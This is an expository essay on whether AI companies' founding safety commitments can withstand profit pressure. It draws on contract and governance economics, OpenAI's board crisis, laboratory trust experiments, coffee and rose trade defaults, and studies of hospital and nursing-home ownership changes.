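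Evidence on whether the nonprofit form protects quality is limited. Glaeser and Shleifer cite a finding that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm. Some studies of hospitals found no clear difference in quality. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that researchers may struggle to measure the kind of quality that a court can't verify. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to refute.

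The calculation depends on the w of whoever actually makes the decision, which may not match the organization's legal form. Hart notes that a non-profit can turn savings into higher salaries, which brings w closer to 1. OpenAI went further when it created for-profit subsidiaries under its non-profit parent. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, employees moved from the non-profit to one of these subsidiaries and received equity. The parent was still a non-profit, but w was again close to 1 for the people who built and released the models.

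By contrast, a director who gets nothing from profit has a w of zero, so no gain is large enough to tempt her. Non-profits often fill their boards with donors or people who have little use for perks. But Glaeser (2002) observes in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* that such boards are rarely responsible to anyone outside the organisation, and argues that non-profits often come to resemble workers' cooperatives as a result. A board with no financial interest may be honest and still have too little power over the staff.

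### When founders need more money than they can promise to repay

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton explained in 1992 why founders who care about more than money may have to give up control to raise funding. In their model, a founder with no wealth needs an investor who cares only about financial returns, while the founder also gets private benefits from the project. Hart's *Financial Contracting* (2001) gives personal satisfaction, reputation and jobs for relatives as examples of such benefits. Attachment to a mission fits in the same category.

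Suppose founders can run a lab cautiously or commercially. A cautious lab returns 60 in cash and gives the founders satisfaction they value at 80. A commercial lab returns 120 in cash but gives them no such satisfaction. Nobody can define "cautious" precisely enough for a contract, so whoever controls the lab will choose how to run it.

If the founders need 50, they can keep control, because investors know that even a cautious lab will return 60, which is enough to repay them. If the founders need 90, investors will refuse to fund a lab that returns only 60. The founders have no money to make up the difference, and they can't transfer their satisfaction to investors. Investors will put up the 90 if they get control, because they will then run the lab commercially and earn 120. The founders can keep the remaining 30, which is better for them than having no lab. The founding commitment has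 then eroded with everyone's agreement, even though the cautious lab would have been worth 140 in total and the commercial lab is worth 120.

The founders might hope to keep control and have investors pay them later to switch to the commercial strategy. Goldstein's Wharton School lecture slides, *Financial Contracting*, show why this may not help. If the founders have enough bargaining power, they will keep the entire gain from the switch. Investors expect this, so they still count on only 60.

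Aghion and Bolton propose making control depend on events. If investors take control in one of two equally likely situations, they can expect the average of 60 and 120, which is the 90 they need. Ideally, they have control when a purely commercial decision would do the least damage to what the founders care about. Hart reports that Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found many such arrangements in a study of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. Investors typically took full control if the company did badly and gave up most of their control if it did very well.

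Founders therefore don't have to lose control as their company grows. If they need to raise 900 and can credibly promise investors 1,000, they are in a better position than when they needed 90 and could promise 60. Kaplan and Strömberg found that investors had less control in later funding rounds, which Hart explains by saying that the company then needs less cash relative to its expected profits. AI companies may be an exception, since each generation of models has required more computing power and they have had to raise very large sums before making comparable profits. OpenAI justified its move towards a for-profit structure by arguing that donations and capped profits couldn't cover these costs.

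Founders can retain control of a lab without honoring their safety commitments. Investors might accept founder control because a cautious lab would still earn them large returns, or because they expect the founders to run it commercially anyway. The share structure would look the same in both cases, so an outsider could not use it to tell them apart.

### Takeovers and amoral drift

Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that a takeover can make money by breaking promises. Employees may accept modest pay early in their careers, or learn skills that are useful only to their employer, because they trust the managers to reward them later. Once the employees have done this, the reward is just a cost to the shareholders. The managers who made the promise may keep it out of conscience or to protect their reputations. But a bidder who never promised anything can buy the company, replace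 those managers and keep the money. Part of the premium the bidder pays shareholders then comes from the rewards the employees were promised.

A founding commitment can fail in the same way even if no founder changes her mind. But a takeover premium isn't in itself evidence of a broken promise, because a bidder may also pay more for a company he expects to run better.

Shareholders who share a company's values may still sell it to a buyer who doesn't. Hart and Zingales (2017) explain why in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. Suppose a company has a million shares worth $100 each. Polluting would raise the share price to $110 but do $30 of damage per share, and most shareholders would rather keep the company clean. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $105 a share. A shareholder with 100 shares gains $500 by selling. She feels responsible for the pollution only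 to the extent that her decision affects whether the bid succeeds, and with a million shares outstanding, her 100 almost certainly won't change the result. She sells, and so do the others, although together they gain $5 million from a change that does $30 million of damage.

Directors can foresee this, and they may have the company pollute first so that a bidder has nothing to offer shareholders. Many also believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so they may do the same even without a bidder. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. Altiorem's *Companies should maximize shareholder welfare not market value*, a summary of their paper, notes that clean companies can become dirty but the reverse is rare. The damage to a founding commitment is therefore likely to last.

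Hart and Zingales suggest letting shareholders vote on company policy. A shareholder's vote affects her own gain only if it changes the result, so she has no private reward for voting against her conscience. Founders can also protect the company with charter clauses, shares that carry extra votes or a board that outsiders can't easily remove. However, *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic increase in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, sometimes for steps that may reduce a company's market value.

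### Formal authority and real authority

Even a party with the right to decide may have little control in practice. In 1997, Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. A board that doesn't know enough to judge a proposal will often do best to approve what its executives recommend, if their interests are close enough to its own.

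Suppose a board has the formal right to make every decision but forms its own view on only one in five, while the executives have a well-informed preference on nine in ten. The board really makes 20% of the decisions. The executives make 72%, which is nine-tenths of the remaining 80%, and in the last 8% nobody knows enough to propose anything. A mission guardian therefore needs time, expert staff and access to test results as well as votes. If it suspects that the executives no longer share its aims, it can reject whatever it can't check, but then it will also block many good proposals.

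A board may also be well informed and still lack real authority because other people can make its decision too damaging to carry out, as happened when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, uses that case to revise Hart and Zingales's theory. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies with no dispersed shareholders who might sell to a bidder, and both had limited what investors could do. According to the chapter, these safeguards left them exposed to employees and suppliers, whom they had paid in equity. These "superstakeholders" want high profits, as shareholders do, and the company can't do without them.

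OpenAI let employees sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the old price would have been worth about $2.8 million at the new one. If delaying a model reduced the company's value by 10%, an employee holding those shares would have lost $100,000 before the increase and about $280,000 after it. Her financial incentive to support an early release therefore grew with the valuation.

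When the board dismissed Altman, outside investors were pulling out of employee share sales and considering valuing the equity at zero, so employees had a great deal to lose. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. Altman had once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would practically paralyse the company. OpenAI depended on Microsoft much as the power station in Hart's example depends on the mine beside it.

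In its own words, the chapter "can only speculate" about what happened, and money isn't the only plausible motive. Employees may have trusted Altman more than a board that explained little, or feared that the mission would collapse along with the company. The letter threatening to resign would have looked the same whatever their motive. It would help to know whether employees with little equity were less likely to sign, or how the staff would have reacted if the board had dismissed a chief executive for being too cautious.

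More importantly, many of these employees joined for the mission and can leave if the company abandons it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. In the chapter's account, staff are dangerous because they are hard to replace, but this also puts them in a good position to enforce the mission. Equity may even help, because someone who has already sold shares worth millions can afford to resign on principle.

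This is a serious objection to the idea that equity inevitably turns staff against the mission. But employees who leave to enforce a promise may forfeit unvested shares, and those who leave over safety are probably the people who cared most about it, so the staff who remain will object less next time. Whether employees put the mission ahead of their equity may depend on when they can sell. Those waiting for a first sale have the strongest reason to protect the share price, while those who have already sold most of their shares are freer to act on their beliefs.

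The chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had itself drifted from the mission could manipulate the results, so the chapter prefers to have an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, judge them. These awards also typically run for three years, and some harms could take much longer to appear. Another proposal is low-interest debt that turns into equity if the founders abandon the mission. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company, which gives them a reason to oppose abandonment. The main obstacle is finding enough lenders who will accept a low return for the sake of the mission.

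### Contracts as reference points, and guiding principles

In the theories described so far, people who lose an argument about an unclear promise either accept the result or leave. In 2008, Hart and Moore added a third response, which they called shading. People treat the original contract as a reference point for what they deserve, and if they get less, they retaliate in small ways that no contract can prevent. A supplier might deliver work that is barely good enough, and a disappointed AI researcher might stop volunteering ideas.

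Hart gives an example in which a buyer values a product at 20. The seller's cost will be either 10 or 16, and they learn which only after signing. A flexible contract lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16. If the cost is 10, he pays 10. The seller feels entitled to 16, so she feels shortchanged by 6. If she retaliates in a way that reduces his gain by half that amount, it falls from 10 to 7. A fixed price of 10 causes no resentment, because both accepted it at the start, but they can't trade if the cost is 16. The buyer therefore does better with the fixed price if the chance of a high cost is below about 43%.

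A vague founding commitment is like the flexible contract. It lets the company adapt, but each side tends to read it in its own favour and resents the other's interpretation. That resentment leads to retaliation, which doesn't necessarily restrain the company. In the model, each dollar the company concedes reduces its losses from retaliation by less than a dollar, so a company that cares only about money will concede nothing.

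Frydlinger and Hart propose writing guiding principles into formal contracts, as a middle course between an exhaustive contract and a handshake. The principles are loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. In a simplified version of the model, two parties who ignore each other's interests disagree completely about what is fair after an unforeseen event, so one offers no concession and the other expects a full one. If each gives the other's interests a weight of 30%, one offers 30% of the full concession and the other expects 70%. The gap falls from 100% to 40% of the full concession, and retaliation shrinks in proportion.

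The example of the overworked hospital doctors comes from a real dispute on Vancouver Island, where the health authority wouldn't pay for more hours. Some doctors stopped admitting patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the administration temporarily suspended some doctors' hospital privileges. In 2018 the two sides signed a contract with guiding principles. When Covid-19 arrived and the number of patients fell by 60%, they agreed on shorter hours and lower pay, and every doctor kept a job.

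This is encouraging but weak evidence. The two sides also began meeting regularly and adopted a shared vision, so the principles may not have caused the result. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with participants, and Frydlinger advises companies on such contracts, although he did not work on this one.

An AI company could write similar principles into its agreements with staff, investors or trustees, which would give them common ground for arguing about cases the founders never considered. But in the model, one party still decides how much to concede, and the principles only change what it thinks is reasonable. Frydlinger and Hart stress that the parties need many discussions before they understand the principles and are willing to follow them. An investor who later bought control would inherit the principles without having taken part in those discussions.

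## Experiments and trade records: do unwritten agreements fail when breaking them pays more?

In repeated-game models, people keep an unwritten promise only while the gain from breaking it is smaller than the value of continued trust. Economists have looked for this pattern in laboratories, where they set the payoffs, and in the coffee and flower trades, where they can use market prices to estimate what a supplier would gain by breaking a promise to a buyer. The trade records fit the models fairly well. In the experiments, though, some people kept their word even when breaking it would have earned them more, and others spent their own money to punish a partner.

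### Repeated dealing in the laboratory

In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) had students in Zurich trade for 15 rounds in a market with seven buyers and ten sellers. A buyer offered a price between 1 and 100 and asked for a quality between 1 and 10. A seller who accepted could deliver any quality. Each point of quality was worth 10 to the buyer, while the seller's cost rose from 0 at the lowest quality to 18 at the highest. At a price of 40 and a quality of 7, each side earned 30. If the seller delivered a quality of 1 at that price, the seller earned 10 more and the buyer lost 30.

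The researchers ran this market in three versions, with a total of 238 participants. In the main version, everyone kept the same identification number, so a buyer could return to a good seller and drop a bad one. In the second, the numbers changed every round, so buyers could not do this. In the third, the computer enforced the quality the buyer had asked for.

Without enforcement, average quality was 3.3 when buyers couldn't return to the same seller and 6.9 when they could. With full enforcement it was 9.3, so the prospect of repeat business closed about 60% of the gap. Buyers and sellers who could deal repeatedly also split the gains about equally.

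Everyone knew that round 15 was the last. If all the sellers had been selfish, and everyone had known it, they would have delivered a quality of 1 throughout. But some sellers delivered decent quality even to strangers they could never identify again. Such sellers give selfish ones a reason to behave well too, because a buyer who thinks he has found a fair seller will come back. Selfish sellers should then stop pretending near the end, and average quality did fall sharply in the final rounds, after rising slowly for most of the session. It didn't fall in the version with changing numbers, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. The gain from cheating was the same in round 15 as in round 5, but by round 15 sellers had no future business to lose.

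The same team later reversed the shortage in *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2011). This market had ten buyers and seven sellers, so a seller who cheated one buyer could easily find another. The table compares the two markets.

| Who is scarce | Version | Average quality | Average price | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit | Trades in relationships of six or more rounds |
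|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Fixed numbers | 6.9 | 40 | 29 | 29 | 45% |
| Buyers | Changing numbers | 3.3 | 24 | 9 | 21 | – |
| Buyers | Enforced quality | 9.3 | 33 | 60 | 17 | 4% |
| Sellers | Fixed numbers | 6.7 | 54 | 13 | 44 | 23% |
| Sellers | Changing numbers | 4.9 | 42 | 8 | 35 | – |
| Sellers | Enforced quality | 9.6 | 73 | 23 | 56 | 2% |

Better alternatives made relationships less stable. When buyers were scarce, sellers accepted 98% of the offers they got from the buyer they had just served. When sellers were scarce, they accepted 72%, and most of those who refused went to a buyer who paid at least as much. Quality also began to fall earlier when sellers were scarce, and fell further at the end. The share of trades in lasting relationships dropped too, but it varied so much between sessions that the drop could be chance. Yet average quality hardly changed. Brown and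 colleagues attribute this to higher prices, because buyers had to pay more to attract anyone and fair-minded sellers responded to generous offers with better work, even outside a lasting relationship.

This result is a problem for the prediction that a promise weakens when the promisor's fallback improves. An AI company that investors and customers compete for resembles the scarce sellers, and the experiment suggests that it might keep delivering good quality because people treat it well. But in the experiment, the buyer who paid the generous price also received the quality. If investors pay a high price for a company's shares, a grateful company will want to give them high returns, which does nothing for the public and may conflict with a safety promise. The researchers also ran the two markets in different years and did not assign people to them randomly, so the near-identical quality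 scores across the two markets are weaker evidence than the comparisons within each market.

### Retaliation that costs money

Some agreements fail even though breaking them doesn't pay. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory that people resent getting less than their contract let them hope for. They ran an experiment with 328 participants, again students in Zurich, and reshuffled the trading groups every round to limit the role of reputation.

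Each buyer first chose between a fixed-price and a flexible contract. Two sellers then competed in an auction that started at 35 and rose until one of them accepted. The auction set the price in a fixed-price contract but only the minimum in a flexible one, where the buyer could later choose any price from that minimum up to 140. Next, both sides learned the seller's cost, which was 20 in four cases out of five and 80 otherwise. When the cost was 80, the fixed price was too low for any trade. Finally, the seller chose between normal and low quality. Low quality reduced the product's value to the buyer from 140 to 100 and cost the seller 5 more to produce, so a seller who cared only about money would never have chosen it.

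When costs were low, sellers with a fixed price delivered normal quality 94% of the time. Sellers with a flexible contract did so only 75% of the time, even though their buyers paid more (about 51 on average, compared with 41 under fixed prices). When buyers paid close to the minimum the flexible contract allowed, sellers delivered normal quality less than 60% of the time. Buyers earned more on average from fixed prices (78) than from flexible contracts (69), even though a fixed price meant no trade in a fifth of cases.

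These averages hide large differences between sellers. Of the 68 sellers, 27 never delivered low quality and 24 delivered it only under flexible contracts. The other 17 delivered it at least once under a fixed price, which the theory doesn't predict.

Fehr and colleagues then lowered the top of the flexible range from 140 to 95. When costs were high, 95 was now the only possible price, slightly below the previous average of 98. Sellers nevertheless provided normal quality 95% of the time, up from 70%. They accepted a lower price more readily when a higher one was impossible. In another variation, a random device set the terms instead of an auction, and the rate of normal quality under fixed prices fell from 94% to 84%. People seem to resent a low price less if they agreed to it in open competition.

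A promise of "safety first" leaves staff even more room for high hopes than the flexible contract left the sellers. These results suggest that founders could reduce later resentment by saying early how much testing they plan to do. That would work equally well if they planned only a month of testing, so it would help reduce conflict inside the company without necessarily making anyone safer.

Unlike founders, the buyers and sellers in Fehr and colleagues' experiment could not agree informally in advance on what the price should be once they knew the cost. The experiment therefore shows how people react when someone uses discretion against them, but not whether an earlier conversation would have prevented the quarrel.

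### Does more money make people less honest?

In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn, Michel André Maréchal and colleagues used lost wallets to do what none of these experiments did, which was to raise the sum a dishonest person could keep while keeping everything else the same. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and other places in 40 countries, saying they had found them in the street. The researchers then counted how many employees emailed the owner.

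Employees reported about 40% of the wallets that contained no money and 51% of those that contained around $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with about $94. There, employees reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one.

These results contradict the idea that more money makes people less honest. Cohn and colleagues think that people care about the owner's loss and dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that keeping a fuller wallet feels more like theft. Applied to the condition for keeping a promise, this means that people's aversion to dishonesty grew faster than the temptation. A founder whose conscience works this way could resist a growing temptation without any threat of punishment.

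The pattern found with $94 may not hold for billions of dollars, and the amount isn't the only difference. The employee with the wallet knew whom she would be robbing and of how much, and she had no respectable argument for keeping the money. An executive who shortens a safety test can much more easily avoid feeling like a thief, because she imposes a small chance of harm on people she will never identify, shares the decision with colleagues, and may sincerely believe that the world is better off if her company stays ahead.

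### Coffee mills that sold to someone else

Coffee exporters can gain more by breaking an agreement than participants in laboratory experiments can. In *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* (2019), Blouin and Macchiavello studied 967 loans from one lender to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. The loans averaged $473,000, and a typical mill sold less than $4 million of coffee a year.

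Before the harvest, a mill agrees to deliver coffee to a foreign buyer on a later date. A lender advances money against that agreement, and the mill uses the money to buy coffee cherries from farmers and process them. When the coffee arrives, the buyer repays the lender directly. All of this is in writing, but the mills, buyers and loan officers the researchers interviewed agreed that the sale contracts are almost impossible to enforce in court or through arbitration. Mills deliver mainly because they want future business from the buyer and the lender.

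Some coffee contracts fix the price in advance, so if the world price then rises, a mill can make more by selling the coffee to somebody else. Other contracts set the price at the world price on delivery, plus or minus an agreed amount, so a mill gains nothing by switching buyers when the market rises. Blouin and Macchiavello could therefore use this second group as a natural comparison for the fixed-price contracts.

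They also had to separate unexpected price rises from those the parties had expected, so they divided the world price on each contract's delivery date by the futures price for that date when the parties signed. For every 10% by which the world price exceeded the futures price, the default rate on fixed-price contracts rose by about three percentage points. The default rate on the other contracts didn't rise measurably.

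#### Unwilling or unable?

This doesn't yet prove that mills broke their word for money, because they may have been unable to deliver. When the world price rises during the harvest, farmers demand more for their cherries, and a mill whose own selling price is fixed may run out of cash.

To rule this out, the researchers looked at deliveries due after the harvest, when mills had already bought and processed their coffee and made nearly all their payments to farmers. A price rise at that point can only make a mill richer. They compared shipments due in the two weeks before a sudden price rise of at least 3% with shipments due in the two weeks after it. Among fixed-price contracts, about 5.5% of the earlier shipments ended in default, and the rate was 14 percentage points higher for the later ones. Defaults again did not increase among contracts whose price followed the market. The comparison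 covers only 123 contracts, but windows of one and three weeks gave similar results.

Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that between 42% and 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, meaning that the mill could have delivered and chose not to. The default rate was 14.5% when prices turned out higher than predicted and 6.8% when they didn't. That difference of 7.7 points is 59% of the overall default rate of 13%. The researchers treat 59% as an upper limit because some of the extra defaults may reflect higher payments to farmers. The 42% estimate comes from the comparison of shipments after the harvest.

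Almost none of the mills that defaulted went out of business, which also suggests that they weren't in real trouble. They did lose their relationship with the lender, which was less likely to lend again if the default coincided with a price jump. The lender apparently used the world price to judge whether a mill had chosen to default or had been unable to deliver.

#### How much temptation a relationship could bear

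The researchers also estimated that, for the median contract, a mill's good relationship with the buyer and lender was worth 44% of the contract's value. Suppose a mill has promised coffee for $100,000. If the market price is 30% higher on the delivery date, the mill can gain $30,000 by selling elsewhere but would lose a relationship worth $44,000, so it delivers. If the price is 60% higher, it can gain $60,000, so it defaults. In the data, defaults climbed most steeply when prices were 50% to 80% above the prediction. However, the 44% comes from a model that assumes mills reason this way, so the match is not independent evidence that they do.

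Most mills kept their promises even when prices rose unexpectedly. By the researchers' definition, 14.5% of fixed-price contracts ended in default. But the records come from the lender, who sees late and missing repayments but not the coffee deliveries. In a further 12% of scheduled deliveries, the mill or a different buyer repaid the loan on time, which often means that the original buyer never got the coffee. Including these cases did not change the main pattern.

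Some broken promises don't show up in the records. Several buyers said suppliers had asked for a higher price after the market rose, and one said he usually agreed. Enforcing the contract was "almost impossible", and refusing could mean losing the supplier. In the lender's files, a delivery at a renegotiated price would look like a kept promise. By the definitions used for founding commitments, this is an agreed renegotiation, but the buyer agreed because he had no good alternative. The consent of an AI company's early donors or staff to weaker terms may mean equally little if the company could have gone ahead without them.

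#### Removing the temptation

Buyers and mills knew about the risk and adjusted their contracts to it. In the researchers' model, a mill with a valuable relationship gets a fixed price, which protects it against a fall in the market, while a mill that buyers trust less gets a price that follows the market. Strategic defaults therefore appear among the more trusted mills, because the others don't get contracts they could profit from breaking. This caution reduces production, and Blouin and Macchiavello calculate that the average mill would produce about 16% more if courts could enforce the contracts.

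A founding commitment probably can't copy the market-linked contract, which removes the temptation to break it by giving the mill the whole gain from a price rise. An AI company could remove its own temptation by promising to be only as careful as the market allows, but the point of promising to put safety first was to give up some commercial gains.

When the world price of coffee falls, a buyer with a fixed-price contract could save money by refusing the shipment and buying elsewhere, but the researchers found no sign that buyers did this. The main reason is that buyers insure themselves against price changes in the financial markets, so a buyer who refuses a shipment risks failing to meet another obligation that a court will enforce. An AI company could similarly tie its unwritten promise to an enforceable one, for example by agreeing with its insurers or large customers that it will lose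 their business or pay a penalty if it drops certain tests.

### Roses, and competition among coffee mills

In *The value of relationships*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) studied Kenyan rose farms that sell to regular foreign buyers and could also sell at the Dutch auctions. Auction prices predictably rise sharply before Valentine's Day. A farm can then make much more money by selling at auction instead of supplying its regular buyer, and suing the farm across borders would cost the buyer too much.

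The farms keep supplying their regular buyers anyway. If a farm could earn an extra $20,000 by diverting a week's roses to the auction and doesn't, the relationship must be worth at least $20,000 to the farm. *The value of international business relationships*, a summary of the research from Microeconomic Insights, states that "a relationship is only as valuable as the largest temptation it can resist". This way of valuing a relationship gives only a minimum, since a farm that turned down $20,000 might also have turned down $50,000.

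Macchiavello and Morjaria found that relationships between rose farms and their buyers become more valuable with age, and that this value limits how much the two sides trade. If a buyer orders more roses than the relationship can support, the farm has too much to gain by selling them elsewhere. Unwritten trade agreements may hold so often partly because the parties keep them small enough to withstand the temptations they can foresee. The founders of AI companies, by contrast, made open-ended promises before anyone knew how large the temptation to break them would be.

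A wave of ethnic violence in Kenya then provided a harsher test, because it suddenly left exporters with too few roses for all their buyers. Deliveries held up best in relationships of middling age and were lower in both the newest and the oldest, even though the oldest were the most valuable. Macchiavello and Morjaria argue that neither the threat of punishment nor mutual insurance can explain this by itself, and that reputation has to play a part. An exporter has little to lose with a new buyer, but it still has to prove its reliability to a buyer it has supplied for a moderate time. A long-standing buyer has already formed an opinion of the exporter and will probably forgive one missed shipment.

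If people treat AI companies the same way, a company with a long record of caution has more trust to lose, but people will also be quicker to excuse its lapses, and the company may come to rely on that.

The same two economists studied competition between coffee mills in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (2021). Rwandan farmers and mills depend on unwritten arrangements. For example, a mill might help a farmer before the harvest and expect his coffee cherries in return. If another mill opens nearby, the farmer can take the help and sell to the new mill instead. Mills with more competitors had fewer of these arrangements and performed worse. Because places with more mills might also differ in other ways, the researchers used an engineering model of where mills could best operate to isolate the effect of competition. An additional mill left farmers worse off,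 even though it gave them another buyer.

Competition did more damage in Rwanda than in the Zurich laboratory, where quality held up when buyers had to compete for sellers. One likely reason is that the laboratory buyers could still afford to pay sellers generously, even after their average profit fell from 29 to 13. In Rwanda, competition also cut the mills' profits, but this left them with less to offer farmers who stayed loyal. Competition between AI companies might therefore do less harm to their promises while each company is earning large profits than when they are all short of money.

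### How far the results carry over to AI companies

In applying these studies to AI companies, the ratio of the temptation to the value of continued trust matters more than the absolute amount of money. Participants in the Zurich market experiments earned only about 60 Swiss francs for two hours. A coffee mill that diverts a $500,000 shipment is risking its standing over about an eighth of its annual sales, which is a serious decision for its owner. The coffee results are therefore a better guide to AI companies than the laboratory results are, even though the mills' sums are also far smaller than a single AI funding round.

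A more important difference is that the injured party in these studies nearly always finds out and can take its business elsewhere. A buyer in the laboratory sees the quality on his screen, and an importer knows when his coffee hasn't arrived. Even an AI company's employees may not know whether their colleagues dropped a test to save time or because it was no longer useful. The public knows even less and can't take its business elsewhere. Its position is similar to that of the laboratory buyers who couldn't return to good sellers or avoid bad ones, and who got about half the quality that buyers with that choice did.

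Researchers could apply the design of the coffee study to AI companies. A rival's surprise launch is like a sudden price jump because it raises the gain from releasing a model early without making anyone less able to test it. Researchers could compare testing times for models due shortly before such launches with those for models due shortly after. Commitments that are equally easy to keep however intense the competition, such as a promise to publish an annual report, could serve as the comparison group, like the contracts whose price followed the market. If testing shrank after rivals' launches while the reports kept appearing on time, temptation would be a more plausible explanation than general carelessness. The dates would be hard to get because companies don't routinely publish when each test started and finished or which release date they originally planned.

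## Statistical studies of companies that changed owners or adopted a protective legal form

Researchers can use government records of patients and deaths to compare a hospital or nursing home before and after it changes owners, and so test the prediction that an owner who keeps the savings will cut whatever customers can't easily judge. Several studies fit this prediction, but owners choose which institutions to buy or convert, so an institution that changes hands may have declined anyway.

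### Hospitals that became for-profit

Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, studied 73,503 hospital admissions of elderly Americans between 1984 and 1995. The sample included 133 hospitals that switched from government or non-profit ownership to for-profit. They compared each converted hospital's results with its own results at least five years before the switch, and accounted for national trends using hospitals that didn't convert. They also adjusted for patients' age, diagnoses and difficulties with everyday tasks.

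In the first two years after a hospital became for-profit, patients were about nine percentage points more likely to die within a year of admission, compared with an average death rate of 27% for the whole sample. The death rate returned to its old level from the third year on. Staff numbers were lowest in the same first two years, and profit margins ended up about six points higher than they had been long before the conversion. Picone and colleagues suspect that new managers cut skilled staff to raise profits and relented when they saw the consequences. Mortality didn't rise at the 81 hospitals that gave up for-profit status, which suggests that the disruption of a takeover didn't cause the extra deaths.

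Only about 200 of the admissions were at newly converted hospitals in those two years, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 17 points.

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published a much larger study in 2014. It covered 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010, with 1.8 million patients, and 631 that did not. They matched each converting hospital with up to three non-profit ones of similar size, location and teaching status, according to Times-Republican's *From non-profit to for-profit* (2016). They compared the two years before conversion with the two years after, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*. Healthcare Dive reported that margins improved by 2.2% at the converting hospitals and 0.4% at the others, while death rates at the converting hospitals did not change. Harvard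 Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014) reported Jha's conclusion that anyone who wants better hospital care should regard non-profit status as "a distraction". Joynt said more cautiously that quality had not suffered "in the ways that we could measure quality".

The hospitals that converted were often struggling financially. Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014) noted that they were also more likely than other hospitals to be small or medium-sized, to be in the South and not to teach medical students. A hospital that was running out of money might have got worse without a buyer, in which case unchanged quality would mean that the conversion helped.

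It is not clear why the two studies disagree. Both cover the first two years after conversion, so follow-up length can't be the reason. Chance may explain part of the earlier result, but The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* notes that research on conversions in the 1990s generally found higher death rates as well as higher margins. Hospital quality may also have become easier to judge, because Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, began publishing scores for individual hospitals in the 2000s.

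### Nursing homes bought by private equity

Private-equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied about 12,400 American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The sample contains 4.2 million Medicare patients who came for short stays, often to recover from a hospital procedure.

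After the buyouts, patients' chance of dying during their stay or in the following 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, about 2% of the usual rate. But this simple before-and-after comparison probably understates the harm, because the homes also began admitting healthier patients, which should have lowered their death rates.

To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to pick a nursing home near where they live. Living near a home owned by private equity makes a patient more likely to go there but shouldn't otherwise affect her health. By comparing patients whose choice depended on distance, they estimated that private-equity ownership raised the death rate by 11%, or very roughly two extra deaths for every hundred patients.

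Using distance accounts for which patients go to which home, but not for which homes the firms buy. Private-equity firms preferred larger homes in cities, with more lucrative patients. Gupta and colleagues compared each home with itself over time and found no sign that the homes were already getting worse before the buyouts. Their estimate is therefore good evidence of what happened at the homes that private equity bought, though buyouts might have affected other homes differently.

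All of these homes were already for-profit, so the buyouts kept the same legal form but changed how hard the owners pushed for profit. Interest payments more than tripled after the buyouts, and quality declined mostly in homes with larger debts. An AI company could come under similar pressure without changing its charter, for example by borrowing heavily to build data centres.

### Why quality fell in one setting and held up better in the other

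If hidden quality is the easiest to cut, nursing homes should be more vulnerable to such cuts than hospitals. Hospital patients often have a referring doctor who can notice poor treatment. Many nursing-home residents are too ill or confused to compare homes, and families respond little, if at all, to the government's star ratings. Homes also get 75% of their revenue from the government on average, so a family that notices bad care may not be the one paying for it.

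The changes inside the nursing homes fit this explanation. After buyouts, nursing assistants, who help residents move around and keep them clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. But the homes employed more registered nurses, who do the most medical work, and care for the sickest patients does not seem to have worsened. The increase in deaths came mainly from lower-risk patients, who depend more on ordinary attention. Gupta and colleagues also cite Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity increased the availability of nurses where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced little.

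The hospital evidence is less clear. Picone and colleagues expected for-profit owners to avoid cuts that might kill patients while they were still in hospital, because outsiders can trace those deaths to the hospital more easily than deaths months later. The estimated increases in deaths within 30 days and within a year were both about a third of the normal rate. Only the one-year increase was statistically significant, because the 30-day estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The results therefore don't show that hospitals protected the outcomes outsiders could see.

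More recent comparisons of for-profit and non-profit hospitals have mixed results. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that heart-attack patients at for-profit hospitals were slightly less likely to die during their first stay (6.26%, compared with 6.53% at non-profits) but more likely to need readmission within 30 days. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* found that 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at non-profits. Neither study followed hospitals through a change of owner, so both results could reflect differences in location or patients.

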